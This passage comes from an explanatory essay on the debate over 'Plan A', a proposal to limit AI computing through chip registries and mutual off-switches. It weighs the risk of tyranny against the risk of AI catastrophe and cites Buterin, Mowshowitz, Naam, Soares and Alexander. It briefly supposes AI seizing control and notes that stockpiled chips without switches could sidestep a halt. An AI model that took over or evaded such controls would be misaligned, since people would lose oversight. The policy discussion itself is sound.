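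He replies that doing nothing concentrates power too. If the race continues and AI does not seize control, he expects one company to win, and either to take most of the wages in the economy or to merge gradually with the most ambitious people in its government. The AI Futures Project predicts that under Plan A, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader by 2035. This is a serious argument, since a critic who fears tyranny has to compare the plan with what would happen without it. But the forecast assumes that both governments keep to the parts of the deal that limit their own power, and these would be the easiest parts to drop.

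Buterin thinks people underrate the differences between kinds of pause button. In a comment reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Buterin welcomed the mutual switches because they would let one of a few actors trigger a worldwide halt without exempting itself. But the halt would be worldwide only if the other side retaliated, and an attacker who had stockpiled chips without switches might not care.

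### The chance of catastrophe without controls

Mowshowitz observes that most people who call limits on computing authoritarian do not expect superintelligence soon. One example is Ramez Naam, a technology writer who accused Plan A of violating at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments. Naam accepts that Plan A is meant to prevent authoritarianism, but considers its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". He favours outside audits of AI companies, and says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a very fast takeoff and a risk of losing control. Mowshowitz doubts that any evidence would satisfy him.

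The essay on draconian measures fits the pattern less well. It accepts that the danger can't be dismissed just because earlier prophets of doom were wrong, and objects mainly to claims of near certainty. Its position makes sense as a comparison of two risks. Suppose a strict regime would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 20 per cent to 10. If permanent tyranny is about as bad as extinction, the regime is worth having as long as it adds less than 10 percentage points to the chance of tyranny. If it would cut the chance of catastrophe only from 2 per cent to 1, it must add less than one point. Nobody can estimate any of these numbers well, and someone who thinks some tyrannies are worse than extinction, as the essay does, will want a larger cut in the risk of catastrophe for the same added risk of tyranny.

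Others who worry about AI think Plan A is too weak. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that it would work as written, because people working with AI on safety would probably reach wrong answers and continue. He hopes that trying it would at least persuade leaders to stop AI development altogether. The AI Futures Project has some sympathy for a complete stop but thinks such an agreement would not last.

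Buterin says he would side with the plan's detractors if he were confident that AI was a normal technology. If he were sure that superintelligence was coming by 2030, he would lean towards the plan, which he would then consider naive when "every other option is naive squared". He doesn't know which is true. He suggests that the two camps agree in advance on signs of serious trouble, such as unemployment above 25 per cent or an extraordinary pandemic, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them appear. Sceptics could accept this because they expect the signs never to appear.

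Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such a promise and who would keep it, since people have already rushed past many supposed red lines. Switches built into chips would also take years to develop and spread, so governments that waited for mass unemployment would have only the cruder ways of stopping data centres. Alexander expects no government to consider Plan A before 2028 or 2029, and until then he wants only cheap, reversible preparations. Critics who distrust the state would have reason to examine those preparations most closely, because a register of chips and a working off-switch could outlast the emergency that justified them.
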